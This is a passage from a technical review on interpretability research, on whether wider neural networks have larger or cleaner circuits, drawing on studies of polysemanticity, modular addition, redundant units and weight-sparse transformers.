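$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c_i\, w\cdot x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i\Big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$$

The right-hand side is a single neuron, so a researcher can replace the whole group with it and lose nothing, even if the copies send their output to different places.

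Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied how training produces such groups. They trained 200 ReLU neurons on four data points from a function that two neurons can express, starting from large random weights. The network fitted the data within 447 passes, but the neurons' input directions were still widely scattered. Weight decay then shrank the neurons' contributions until about pass 16,000, and by pass 80,000 the surviving neurons had gathered tightly around a few directions. Small initial weights produced the same grouping without weight decay.

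This suggests that training length and method partly determine how diffuse a circuit is. A network that stopped training soon after fitting the data would keep the scattered version. The evidence comes from a tiny problem, and on some other target functions the neurons gathered around more directions than the function needed. Xu and colleagues also saw attention weights align in a transformer trained on an artificial task with weight decay, but they have no theory of the process for transformers.

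### Networks of unlimited width

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) studied what happens as a network's width grows without limit while the task stays the same. They found that the result depends on how the initial weights and learning rates change with width.

Their simplest example has one layer of $n$ neurons whose activities the network multiplies by output weights and adds up. In the neural tangent scaling, output weights have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$. The training signal that reaches a neuron is proportional to its output weight, so a training step changes each neuron's activity by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons and 0.01 for 10,000. The output still changes by a normal amount, because the small changes all push it the same way:

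$$n \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = 1$$

In the limit, no neuron takes on a specific role. The network learns by combining a huge number of random features that training has hardly changed, which is called lazy training, and its mechanism is about as diffuse as possible.

In the mean-field scaling, output weights have a size of about $1/n$, and the input weights get a learning rate $n$ times larger. Each neuron's activity then changes by an amount that does not shrink with width, so neurons do learn features. Yang and Hu proved that, within a broad class of scalings, every stable one in which the network learns anything gives either lazy training or feature learning in the infinite-width limit, but not both. The default scaling becomes lazy when the learning rate is small enough to keep training stable. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) shows that networks in the neural tangent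 limit also learn no features when trained with adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

Even when a network learns features, its circuit can be large. In Yang and Hu's analysis, the neurons of a very wide layer behave roughly like independent draws from one distribution throughout training. If 1% of the neurons take on a role at a width of 10,000, about 1% should do so at 100,000, which means 1,000 neurons instead of 100. Each neuron's role may be easy to name, but the circuit grows in proportion to width and stays the same fraction of the layer.

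These limits are weaker evidence about real language models than they may seem. Yang and Hu point out that the lazy result holds only in the limit, and that networks of finite width with the default scaling do learn features. The heads in GPT-2 small have specific, learned roles, so lazy training describes it poorly. The theory also keeps the input size and training time fixed as width grows, so neurons eventually outnumber the features there are to learn. Language models usually get more training text as they grow, and they probably have more features than neurons at every size. The limits are a guide to what happens when a model has spare capacity. They are also a reason for caution in comparing models, since two developers who scale weights and learning rates differently could get different circuits from the same increase in width.

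### Features that share a neuron by chance

Even when a model has spare neurons, a task may not get neurons of its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that random starting weights can assign two unrelated features to the same neuron and that training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

An earlier post by the group, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works through the mechanism in a variant of the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with $n$ features and $m \ge n$ neurons. A penalty on activity pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, while the pressure to represent a feature pushes its weights up in proportion to their size. Large weights grow and small ones vanish, so the neuron that starts with the strongest link to a feature usually ends up representing it alone. Any two features have a chance of $1/m$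 of starting out strongest on the same neuron. In half of those cases their weights have opposite signs, and the final ReLU removes the interference between them, so nothing drives them apart. The expected number of shared neurons is therefore about

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons at a width of 256 and 4 at a width of 4,096, and the experiments roughly matched it. Eliminating sharing among $n$ features by adding width alone takes about $n^2$ neurons, or 100 million for 10,000 features.

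Greater width does make any one feature less likely to share a neuron, though. With 256 features, the chance falls from about one half at a width of 256 to 3% at 4,096. If features and neurons grow in proportion, the chance stays the same. Incidental polysemanticity therefore explains why extra width may fail to make a circuit cleaner, but it does not predict that larger models have more tangled circuits.

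The toy network saw only one feature at a time. In the comments on the post, a reader predicted that features would almost stop sharing neurons if they sometimes occurred together, and the reply was that most pairs of unrelated features seldom do. If both are right, features that work together in one task should get separate neurons, and the features that share neurons should mostly come from unrelated tasks. The activity penalty is also uncommon in real training, although Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

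Grouping neurons does not help when a single neuron has two roles, because ablating it would damage two tasks. The post suggests duplicating the neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further so that each copy might take over one feature, but it reports no test of this. Researchers also need to know which kind of sharing they have found. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that lists of what neurons respond to are not enough to determine this. To show superposition, researchers have to measure the directions of the features and show that the network can recover more features than it has dimensions.

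### Small rules that each help a little

A larger network may also learn several ways to get the same answer. In the John-and-Mary sentence, it can remove the repeated name, or lower the score of the most recent name or of the subject of the current clause. All three are "John", so each rule favours "Mary" here, and each would help on many other sentences.

Such additions keep lowering the usual training loss even after the model already gets the answer right. If only the two names compete and "Mary" leads by a logit difference of $d$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-d})$. GPT-2 small's average difference is 3.56, which gives a loss of 0.028. A crude rule that adds 0.1 to the difference removes about a tenth of that loss. A small network may have better uses for the neurons this rule needs, while a larger network may have room for it.

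But a crude rule helps less as the main mechanism improves. At a logit difference of 6, the same rule reduces the loss by only a tenth as much, and weight decay removes any rule that reduces the loss by less than it adds to the weight penalty. If a larger model first learns a strong general mechanism, it may never learn the crude rules. If it learns the crude rules first, they may remain alongside the general mechanism for a long time. The theory does not determine which happens.

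Rules for choosing a name can differ even if they agree on every test sentence. For example, in "John thanked Mary and gave a drink to", lowering the score of the most recent name gives the wrong answer, while lowering the subject's score gives the right one. Merging the two rules into a single "find the other person" part would produce a simple diagram that fails on such sentences. The diffuse circuit is hard to read in this case because the model's behaviour really does depend on several mechanisms and on how their effects add up.

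### One broad feature becoming several narrow ones

A small model may have one neuron for "repeated name" where a larger one has separate neurons for repeated names in stories and in news reports. Having separate neurons can lower the loss. If the best boost for the other name is 3 in stories and 5 in news reports, a single neuron might give a boost of about 4 and be off by 1 in both, while two neurons can match both values. Researchers have observed neurons splitting in this way as the Pythia models grow.

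How much a split matters for one task depends on the test sentences. If they all read like stories, the larger model's circuit may contain only the story neuron, which would make it no bigger than the small model's circuit and less entangled with other tasks. If the sentences are mixed, the circuit contains both neurons, and a researcher can group them as "repeated name" when their difference in strength does not matter. Grouping them would hide a real difference if one of them also had another function, such as marking the quoted speaker in a news report.

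Features found with sparse autoencoders need more caution, because the autoencoder itself can split features. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes work by Bricken and colleagues in which larger autoencoders gave finer features for the same block of 512 neurons in an unchanged model. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) traces such splitting to features that often occur together. For example, "name" is active whenever "name beginning with J" is. An autoencoder penalized for each active feature can reduce the penalty by using one entry for J-names and another for all other names, so only one is active at a time. The paper argues this can happen in small autoencoders too. A longer list of features in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model itself has split anything.

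### Testing whether parts are interchangeable

Redundant copies of one rule and competing rules can look alike in a circuit diagram, so researchers have to test what the parts do on different inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the task of copying a word from an earlier sequence. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare words and found different sets of connections. Yet connections found only with one group of words also improved performance on the other words, and in the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits kept at least 99% of their performance. The differences came largely from the search, which has to pick among redundant connections.

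They also checked that their method could detect separate mechanisms by training small transformers on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and use a memorised answer". In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit search and transfer tests also detected the difference. Both experiments treated heads and MLP blocks as whole units, so they could still miss the difference between two rules that used different neurons in the same block.

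## Toy experiments in which only the width changes

Theory does not settle what a network does with spare neurons, so researchers have trained networks of different widths on the same task and examined their internals. In the most controlled of these experiments, they generate the data themselves, so they know every feature in advance and can count the neurons that respond to each one. They can also attribute differences between networks to width because little else has changed.

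### More neurons for the same 512 features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, used data with 512 features. Each feature is active in one example out of 64 and then takes a random value between 0 and 1, so about eight are active at a time. A fixed random matrix $P$ squeezes the list of features $f$ into 64 dimensions, and a network with $k$ neurons has to recover the original list:

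$$x = Pf, \qquad y = L_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(L_1 x + b)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $y$ and $f$. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, the features had to share a limited number of dimensions, and training set their directions. Here the directions are fixed, and the number of neurons for telling the features apart varies. The closest equivalent in a language model would be to widen the MLP blocks and leave the residual stream unchanged.

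To measure how monosemantic neuron $i$ is, Jermyn and colleagues activate each feature $j$ alone at full strength and record the neuron's response, $a_{ij}$. The score is the strongest response divided by the sum of all positive responses:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j a_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\,a_{ij}>0} a_{ij}}$$

Jermyn and colleagues also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron never responds. A neuron that responds to a single feature scores 1. One that responds with strength 1 to one feature and 0.5 to another scores 0.67, and one that responds equally to all 512 scores 0.002. They call a neuron monosemantic if it scores above 0.999. They admit that this cut-off is arbitrary, but in a network with 1,024 neurons they found a distinct group that scored almost exactly 1.

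As Jermyn and colleagues added neurons, the loss fell until the neurons outnumbered the features. After that the loss hardly improved, and extra neurons mostly increased the number of monosemantic ones. The fraction of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about 512 neurons, one per feature, and then declined. They suspect that the widest networks needed more training, because the number of monosemantic neurons in those networks was still rising after the loss had levelled off.

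Jermyn and colleagues changed the batch size along with the width. To make full use of their hardware, they trained a network of $k$ neurons on $2^{23}/k$ examples per step, so a network with 512 neurons saw 16,384 examples and one with 1,024 saw 8,192. Smaller batches make training noisier, much as a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) does, and higher learning rates made these networks more monosemantic. Smaller batches may therefore explain part of the trend with width.

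### Equal loss with very different neurons

Networks with 1,024 neurons trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, five had two, and the other four had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. In the networks trained at low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features, and Jermyn and colleagues could not work out how those networks did the task.

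Networks with the same width and loss could therefore represent a single feature mostly with one neuron or with a large part of the layer. The extra width made the clean solution possible, but the learning rate determined whether training reached it. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of network sit in separate basins of the loss, with no path of equal loss between them. If so, longer training would not turn one into the other.

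The more and less monosemantic networks did not have equal loss on every task. When networks had to compute the absolute values of the features, the more monosemantic ones had lower loss. This matters for circuits because they compute with features as well as store them, but the result comes from only one simple function.

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. As in the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, a negative bias keeps a neuron from responding to weak false readings, which arise because the 512 directions overlap. If each direction has length 1, eight active features of random strength produce a false reading of about $\sqrt{8/(3\cdot 64)} \approx 0.2$ for an absent feature. In one trained network, a typical monosemantic neuron responded only when its feature's strength exceeded about 0.4. When features were four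 times rarer, and interference was lower, the threshold was about 0.3.

Jermyn and colleagues used this pattern to steer training. They started all the biases near −1, so that no neuron responded to anything, and applied a small weight decay to the biases alone. The decay slowly pulled the biases back towards zero until neurons began to respond and learn. The networks became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with a loss comparable to before. On the absolute-value task, the negative start had to be combined with slower decay or a higher learning rate.

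Some features kept two monosemantic neurons, which together gave a more accurate output than one could. A single ReLU neuron's output can bend only once. That bend filters out weak readings, which leaves one straight line to fit everything above the threshold. A second neuron adds another bend, so the output can rise steeply at middling strengths, where the feature may or may not be present, and follow the true value closely at high strengths. Counting neurons per feature would wrongly class the second neuron as redundant.

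Even the cleanest networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons, which numbered 65 when the input had 64 dimensions, 33 when it had 32 and 130 when it had 128. Together they act almost like a linear map that copies the input features to the output. A weak reading might come from a real feature, so the best guess for that feature is slightly above zero, and these neurons raise every output a little in proportion to its input. A linear map that passes through 64 dimensions has a rank of at most 64, so about 64 neurons are enough. If the map is a projection of 512 features onto 64 dimensions, it passes on an average of 64/512, or 12.5%, of each feature, which is consistent with the slopes that Jermyn and colleagues measured, mostly between 9% and 16%. They do not know why there are always slightly more of these neurons than dimensions.

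Each feature's circuit in such a network therefore has one or two neurons of its own and about 65 shared neurons. If the explanation is right, the number of shared neurons depends on the width of the input and should not grow as neurons are added.

Feature frequency limits how far this result applies to language models. As features became more frequent, the number of monosemantic neurons began to fall when about 16 features were active at once in the 64-dimensional stream. At about 128 active features, almost none remained, even with 1,024 neurons. So extra neurons help only when the stream is wide enough for the features that are active together.

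The cleanest results also required more neurons than features, and language models probably have fewer neurons than features. With 256, 384 or 512 neurons, the networks steered towards monosemantic neurons had a slightly higher loss than the others. They had a lower loss only above 512 neurons. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively see polysemanticity as a way to compensate for having too few neurons. A language model that gains neurons and features at the same rate might always have too few.

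### Several circuits for one sum

Recovering features is hardly an algorithm. Modular addition is, and researchers know how networks perform it, so they can ask whether a wider network contains one mechanism or several. The task is addition that wraps round: with a modulus $p$ of 59, 50 + 20 gives 11. A trained network in effect places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, where the whole number $k$ is the circle's frequency. It then combines the two angles and gives every candidate answer $c$ the score

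$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

Each frequency contributes a cosine that equals 1 at the right answer. With one frequency and a modulus of 59, the best wrong answer scores $\cos(2\pi/59) = 0.994$, only 0.006 less than the right one. Another frequency orders the numbers differently around its circle, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on the next. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that earlier studies all found disjoint circuits for the different frequencies. The number of frequencies is therefore the number of parallel circuits the network uses for one task.

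In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) varied the width of the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each input, from 16 to 128, and kept the rest of the network at two hidden layers of 100 neurons. All possible frequencies are present in the random starting weights, and most die out during training. Usually three to five survived, and wider embeddings kept more. When Ding and colleagues kept only one of the surviving frequencies, the network could not do the task. Keeping two left a high loss, and keeping three brought the loss close to zero. They call the increase in surviving frequencies "algorithm redundancy" and suggest that it may make networks more robust but harder to interpret. A search for the smallest faithful circuit would probably return three frequencies and miss any others.

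However, an extra frequency is more than a spare copy, because it widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies give a comfortable gap. If a network uses $m$ frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of $n$, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than $\delta m$, with probability at least $\rho$, whenever

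$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For a modulus of 59, a probability of one half and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 3.3, so four frequencies are enough. Raising the modulus to 5,900 raises the bound to 7.1, so eight are enough. The number of frequencies in the trained networks also grew with the logarithm of the modulus. Adding frequencies beyond this point still helps, because the probability that the network gives to wrong answers falls exponentially as frequencies are added, and the largest gap requires all of them. Ordinary training therefore rewards extra parallel circuits on this task, though the benefit of each additional one shrinks.

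Networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for every number learn all the available frequencies, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding sharply reduced the number of frequencies learned. Both changes add parameters, so a larger network can have fewer parallel circuits if it has more layers but more if it has a wider embedding.

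In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a wide network of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together they covered all 11, with about 47 neurons per frequency. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for 1,024 neurons on a task equivalent to addition modulo 15. The neurons were split almost evenly among its seven distinct frequencies, about 146 each.

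These neurons have the same frequency but different phases, meaning that their waves start at different points on the circle. He and colleagues worked out what one neuron of frequency $\omega$ and phase $\phi$ adds to the score of answer $j$ for inputs $x$ and $y$, using a squared activation in place of the ReLU. It is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega j+2\phi) + \cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\phi)\Big]$$

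The first term in the square brackets peaks at the right answer whatever the phase. The other two are errors that depend on the phase, so they cancel when a group's phases are spread evenly. By this formula, three neurons with phases of 0, 60 and 120 degrees cancel the errors exactly, so a network with large enough weights could cover all 11 frequencies with 33 neurons. The network that He and colleagues trained had 512.

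This circuit is spread diffusely over many neurons, but it is still clean in the sense that one formula describes them all. No neuron gives a reliable answer alone, and a researcher cannot merge a group into one neuron, as they could with copies that read the same direction, because the computation depends on the neurons' different phases. He and colleagues say that a large width makes the mechanism easier to interpret but is not necessary for the network to succeed. With only a few neurons per frequency, the errors would cancel less neatly and the pattern would be harder to see.

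Training also affects how many frequencies a network uses. Ding and colleagues found that without weight decay, all the frequencies survived and the network failed on new sums, while stronger weight decay left fewer frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that, on a modulus of 31, a modified learning rule spread the network's dependence over more frequencies than standard training did. Extreme width can also prevent the usual solution. According to *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime do not show grokking, the sudden jump from memorized examples to a general rule, on such tasks.

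A network trained only on modular addition uses all its spare capacity for that task. In a language model, a fourth or fifth frequency would compete with thousands of other features for the same space. These experiments therefore show how parallel circuits arise when no other task needs the capacity, and a language model would probably keep fewer of them for one simple task.

### Spare units in image classifiers

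Researchers do not know in advance which features an image classifier will learn from real photographs, but they can still vary its width and look for redundancy. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) multiplied the number of units in each layer by 1/4, 1/2, 1, 2 and 4. Here, a unit is a neuron or a filter, and a filter applies the same weights at every position in an image. The team trained several standard designs on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images in ten classes, and some small networks on artificial data. Accuracy stayed level or improved as the networks widened.

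Casper and colleagues counted two kinds of unit that a narrower network could do without. The number of prunable units is how many can be ablated at random without changing more than 20% of the labels the network gives. Redundant units are those whose activity the rest of their layer can account for. Their number is the total number of units minus the number of independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in activity. In all but two cases, the number of such units more than doubled when the width doubled. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 and prunable units in a ResNet56 trained on random labels.

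Suppose 40 of a layer's 100 units are prunable, and doubling the width multiplies the prunable units by 2.2. The wider layer then has 88 prunable units and 112 others, so the number of units the network needs has increased from 60 to 112, while their share of the layer has fallen from 60% to 56%. Casper and colleagues also found that units that were neither prunable nor redundant increased with width, but more slowly than the network. On this measure, a wider network has a larger circuit that makes up a smaller fraction of the network.

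Unlike a prunable unit, which is mostly irrelevant to the circuit, a redundant unit may be essential to it. For example, two identical units with output weights of 50.5 and −49.5 together act like one unit with a weight of 1, yet removing either ruins the output. Casper and colleagues used a construction of this kind to show that redundancy need not make a network robust. Among AlexNets, an early type of image classifier, wider networks developed more prunable units if they began with small random weights and more redundant units if they began with larger ones.

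They also compared how readable the units were by generating the image that most strongly activates each unit and measuring its smoothness. The narrowest and widest ResNet18s differed, but neither was consistently more readable across layers. Smoothness is a crude stand-in for whether a person can name a unit's role, so this is weak evidence either way.

A layer may have many redundant neurons without containing complete copies of itself. Doimo and colleagues looked for such copies in the last hidden layer. They kept a random group of neurons, set the rest to zero and measured the error without further training, repeating this for 500 groups of each size. Above a critical size, a group classified almost all the training images correctly and could predict the activity of the whole layer through a linear map, with nearly uncorrelated errors. They call such a group a clone.

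| Task | Neurons in the last hidden layer | Neurons in the smallest clone | Clones that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 512 | about 50 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 512 | about 100 | about 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 1,024 | about 200 | about 5 |
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | 8,192 | none found | none |

Above the critical size, the excess error (the error beyond that of an average over many networks) fell in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halved it. Averaging independent measurements reduces error at the same rate, which supports the argument that copies help because they cancel noise. The result also suggests that as networks get wider, they first use the extra neurons for new features and then, once they have the features the task requires, for more copies of them.

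Clones appeared only if training included weight decay and continued until the network made no errors on its training images. This does not necessarily conflict with Casper and colleagues' finding that weight decay had only a modest effect, because they counted units whose activity could be predicted from other units, which is a looser standard than requiring a group of units to do the whole layer's job. In both studies, width alone did not determine the form that redundancy took.

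On ImageNet, the widest ResNet50 still misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half of its 8,192 neurons were not enough to reconstruct the rest. Doimo and colleagues conclude that the network was too narrow to represent all the relevant features more than once. Language models probably resemble this network more than the networks with clones, since they cannot predict every next token in their training text. They are therefore unlikely to contain complete copies of a layer, although a few very common features could still have several neurons each.

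## Language models trained with most weights set to zero

In the experiments described so far, nothing in training limited how many neurons or connections a network used for one task. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI added such a limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They trained small language models in which most weights are exactly zero and compared models of different widths. Their results are the clearest evidence from language models that a wider network can have cleaner circuits for the same tasks.

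### Training with a limit on connections

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and a width of 2,048. They were trained on Python code written by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

After each training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps falls steadily from 100% over the first half of training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again later, because each update still applies to all the weights. Gao and colleagues also mildly limit activations, keeping the largest quarter of the values in most parts of the model and setting the rest to zero.

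Unlike weight decay, the cap on nonzero weights discourages duplicate neurons, because each duplicate uses connections that could lower the loss elsewhere.

### Measuring circuits by their connections

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, a variable starts out as a set or a string, and the right continuation depends on which it was. Others test whether the model closes a nested list with two brackets, or puts a colon after "while True" but not after "return True".

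The circuits here are made of much smaller parts than those in most circuit studies. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or the point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, an optimiser learns an on-off switch for each node, where switching a node off freezes its activity at its average over the training text. It searches for the smallest set of nodes that still reaches a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. This target is a fixed loss, not a percentage of each model's own score, so it is no stricter for a more confident model.

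The main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. At equal pretraining loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model, and the ratio was similar at other target losses. Ablating only the circuit nodes in the sparse model badly damaged its performance on the tasks.

Counting edges somewhat favours the sparse model. If ten neurons read the same 30 channels, the dense circuit has 300 incoming edges because none of its weights is zero. A sparse circuit with the same neurons and channels might have 30. So the sixteenfold difference in edges does not mean the dense model uses sixteen times as many neurons for each task.

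### More width with the same number of connections

Comparing sparse and dense models shows the effect of the training rule. To test the effect of size, Gao and colleagues trained wider models under the same rule, with the same number of layers. With the number of nonzero weights also fixed, the wider model had a lower pretraining loss and smaller circuits.

A square weight matrix with 100,000 nonzero entries has an average of 100 per row at a width of 1,000 and 25 at a width of 4,000. Each row belongs to one neuron or channel, so a researcher working out what it does has a quarter as many connections to follow at the larger width.

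The wider model can also do more with the same number of nonzero weights. It can reproduce any narrower one by leaving its extra neurons unconnected, and its nonzero weights can be arranged in many more ways. Recording the positions of the 100,000 nonzero weights takes about 469,000 bits if there are a million positions and about 876,000 if there are 16 million. Training selects the positions as well as the values, so having more positions available can lower the loss.

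A simple example suggests why the extra neurons would go to separating features. Suppose one neuron serves two unrelated features and needs ten connections for each. Replacing it with two neurons of ten connections each would remove the interference without adding connections, whereas copying a neuron that serves one feature would add ten. When connections are scarce and neurons are plentiful, it is therefore easier to separate features than to duplicate neurons. In an ordinary model, neurons are more likely to be the scarce resource.

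The wider model has more neurons but the same number of nonzero weights, so it is larger only in a limited sense. Ordinary scaling increases both. In these experiments, adding nonzero weights at a fixed width lowered the pretraining loss but made the circuits larger, and longer training usually had the same two effects. If width, nonzero weights and training length all increased together, the added width would shrink circuits while the other two changes would tend to enlarge them, so the net effect would depend on the proportions.

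Gao and colleagues also measured cleanness by replacing every node in a circuit with a switch between two fixed values and checking how much the task loss rose. If it rose little, a researcher could describe each node by saying when it is on. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones tended to do better on this test too. At a fixed width, models with more nonzero weights did better, the opposite of the result for circuit size. A model with very few connections may have to pack more information into the strength of each signal.

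### Circuits small enough to draw

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron responds to both opening tokens, each a bracket followed by a single or double quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one.

An attention head in a later layer uses both neurons to predict the closing quotation mark. A head sets its attention weights by matching a query from the current position against a key from each earlier one, and it copies values according to those weights. Here the key depends on the first neuron, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark. The value depends on the second neuron, so the head copies a positive or negative number to the end of the string, and the sign determines which closing mark gets the higher score.

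The head's query seems to be the same for any text. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant across the training text, the loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues hope that circuits like this one could eventually be read directly from the weights, without a set of test sentences.

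Two other circuits were less tidy. One of them, in a different sparse model, counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to need two closing brackets. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as if it were not nested. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction about the unpruned model is better evidence for a circuit than a low loss after pruning.

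But Gao and colleagues had to simplify the circuit by hand. One attention layer largely repeated the work of the layer before it and amplified the result, so they removed the later layer and scaled up the earlier signal. The limit on connections had not eliminated redundancy between layers. The circuit's 6 main channels also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of their description add 1,217 more. They doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without test data for the task. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, has 100 edges to the rest of the network.

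### How far the method reaches

Gao and colleagues have had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem. Even in the small models, a concept often spreads over several nodes that also serve other tasks, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues think much wider models, with millions of neurons per layer instead of thousands, might fix this. But they also acknowledge that a little superposition across small groups of nodes might work better than complete separation, in which case widening the model would not remove it.

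The other obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the hardware for this performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Sparse models cannot use that hardware efficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way.

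They are also unsure whether the approach would work on harder tasks. How a model chooses a quotation mark can be described briefly, but a circuit for a complex behaviour would be enormous at this level of detail, even if every part were readable. They add that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Whether the pruned circuits are faithful

In the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main comparison and then tested whether the pruned circuits do what the full models do. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories, with one dense model of width 128 and three sparse models of widths 1,024 to 4,096. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" in a variant of the John-and-Mary task, and deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark.

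The sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, not edges, so the large number of edges in a dense model cannot explain this result.

The circuits did worse on the faithfulness tests. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the right next word is "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. Pruning found about 30 nodes that did this task with over 95% accuracy, although the full model would not be expected to do it. The ordinary version of the task needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can therefore build a new behaviour out of a model's parts, although it needs more of them.

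Some nodes also changed roles. One responded positively to male names in the full model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another signalled questions only after pruning. In the he-or-she task, the full model used a head that attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended evenly to the whole sentence, and the circuit relied on channels that respond only to names.

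The most serious failure was that pruned models could behave differently from the full model on new inputs. Drori pruned the model with a width of 3,072 on sentences with one man and one woman, such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In these sentences, the right pronoun both matches the first person's gender and is the opposite of the second person's, so either rule would work. The full model was right 89% of the time on such sentences and 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting pruned models gave nearly zero probability to the right pronoun in same-gender sentences, which means they used only the second rule.

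Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before a transformer computes its output. Suppose that 50 nodes each push the score slightly towards "her". If pruning leaves only five, the stream is smaller, so the rescaling magnifies what remains and five nodes can look sufficient. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. On the test with same-gender sentences, fixing it improved the circuits of the model with a width of 3,072 but made those of the narrower model worse. A diffuse mechanism can therefore look clean if the pruning method lets the rescaling make up for the missing parts.

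Drori ablated nodes by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, as Gao and colleagues did. With averages, the he-or-she circuit would have had around 100 nodes but might have been more faithful, so the objection applies less directly to the original circuits. One commenter on the post reported that averages usually gave smaller circuits in their own experiments. Another argued that both methods are too permissive, because in a large network a search can always find sets of nodes whose removal has effects that cancel out. That commenter proposed letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

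Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces the activity of a supposedly irrelevant node with any value the node takes on other text. They argued that replacing nodes with averages should hurt performance far more often than it helps, and so rarely make a model look more interpretable than it is. The nonsense task is evidence against that argument, at least for zero ablation.

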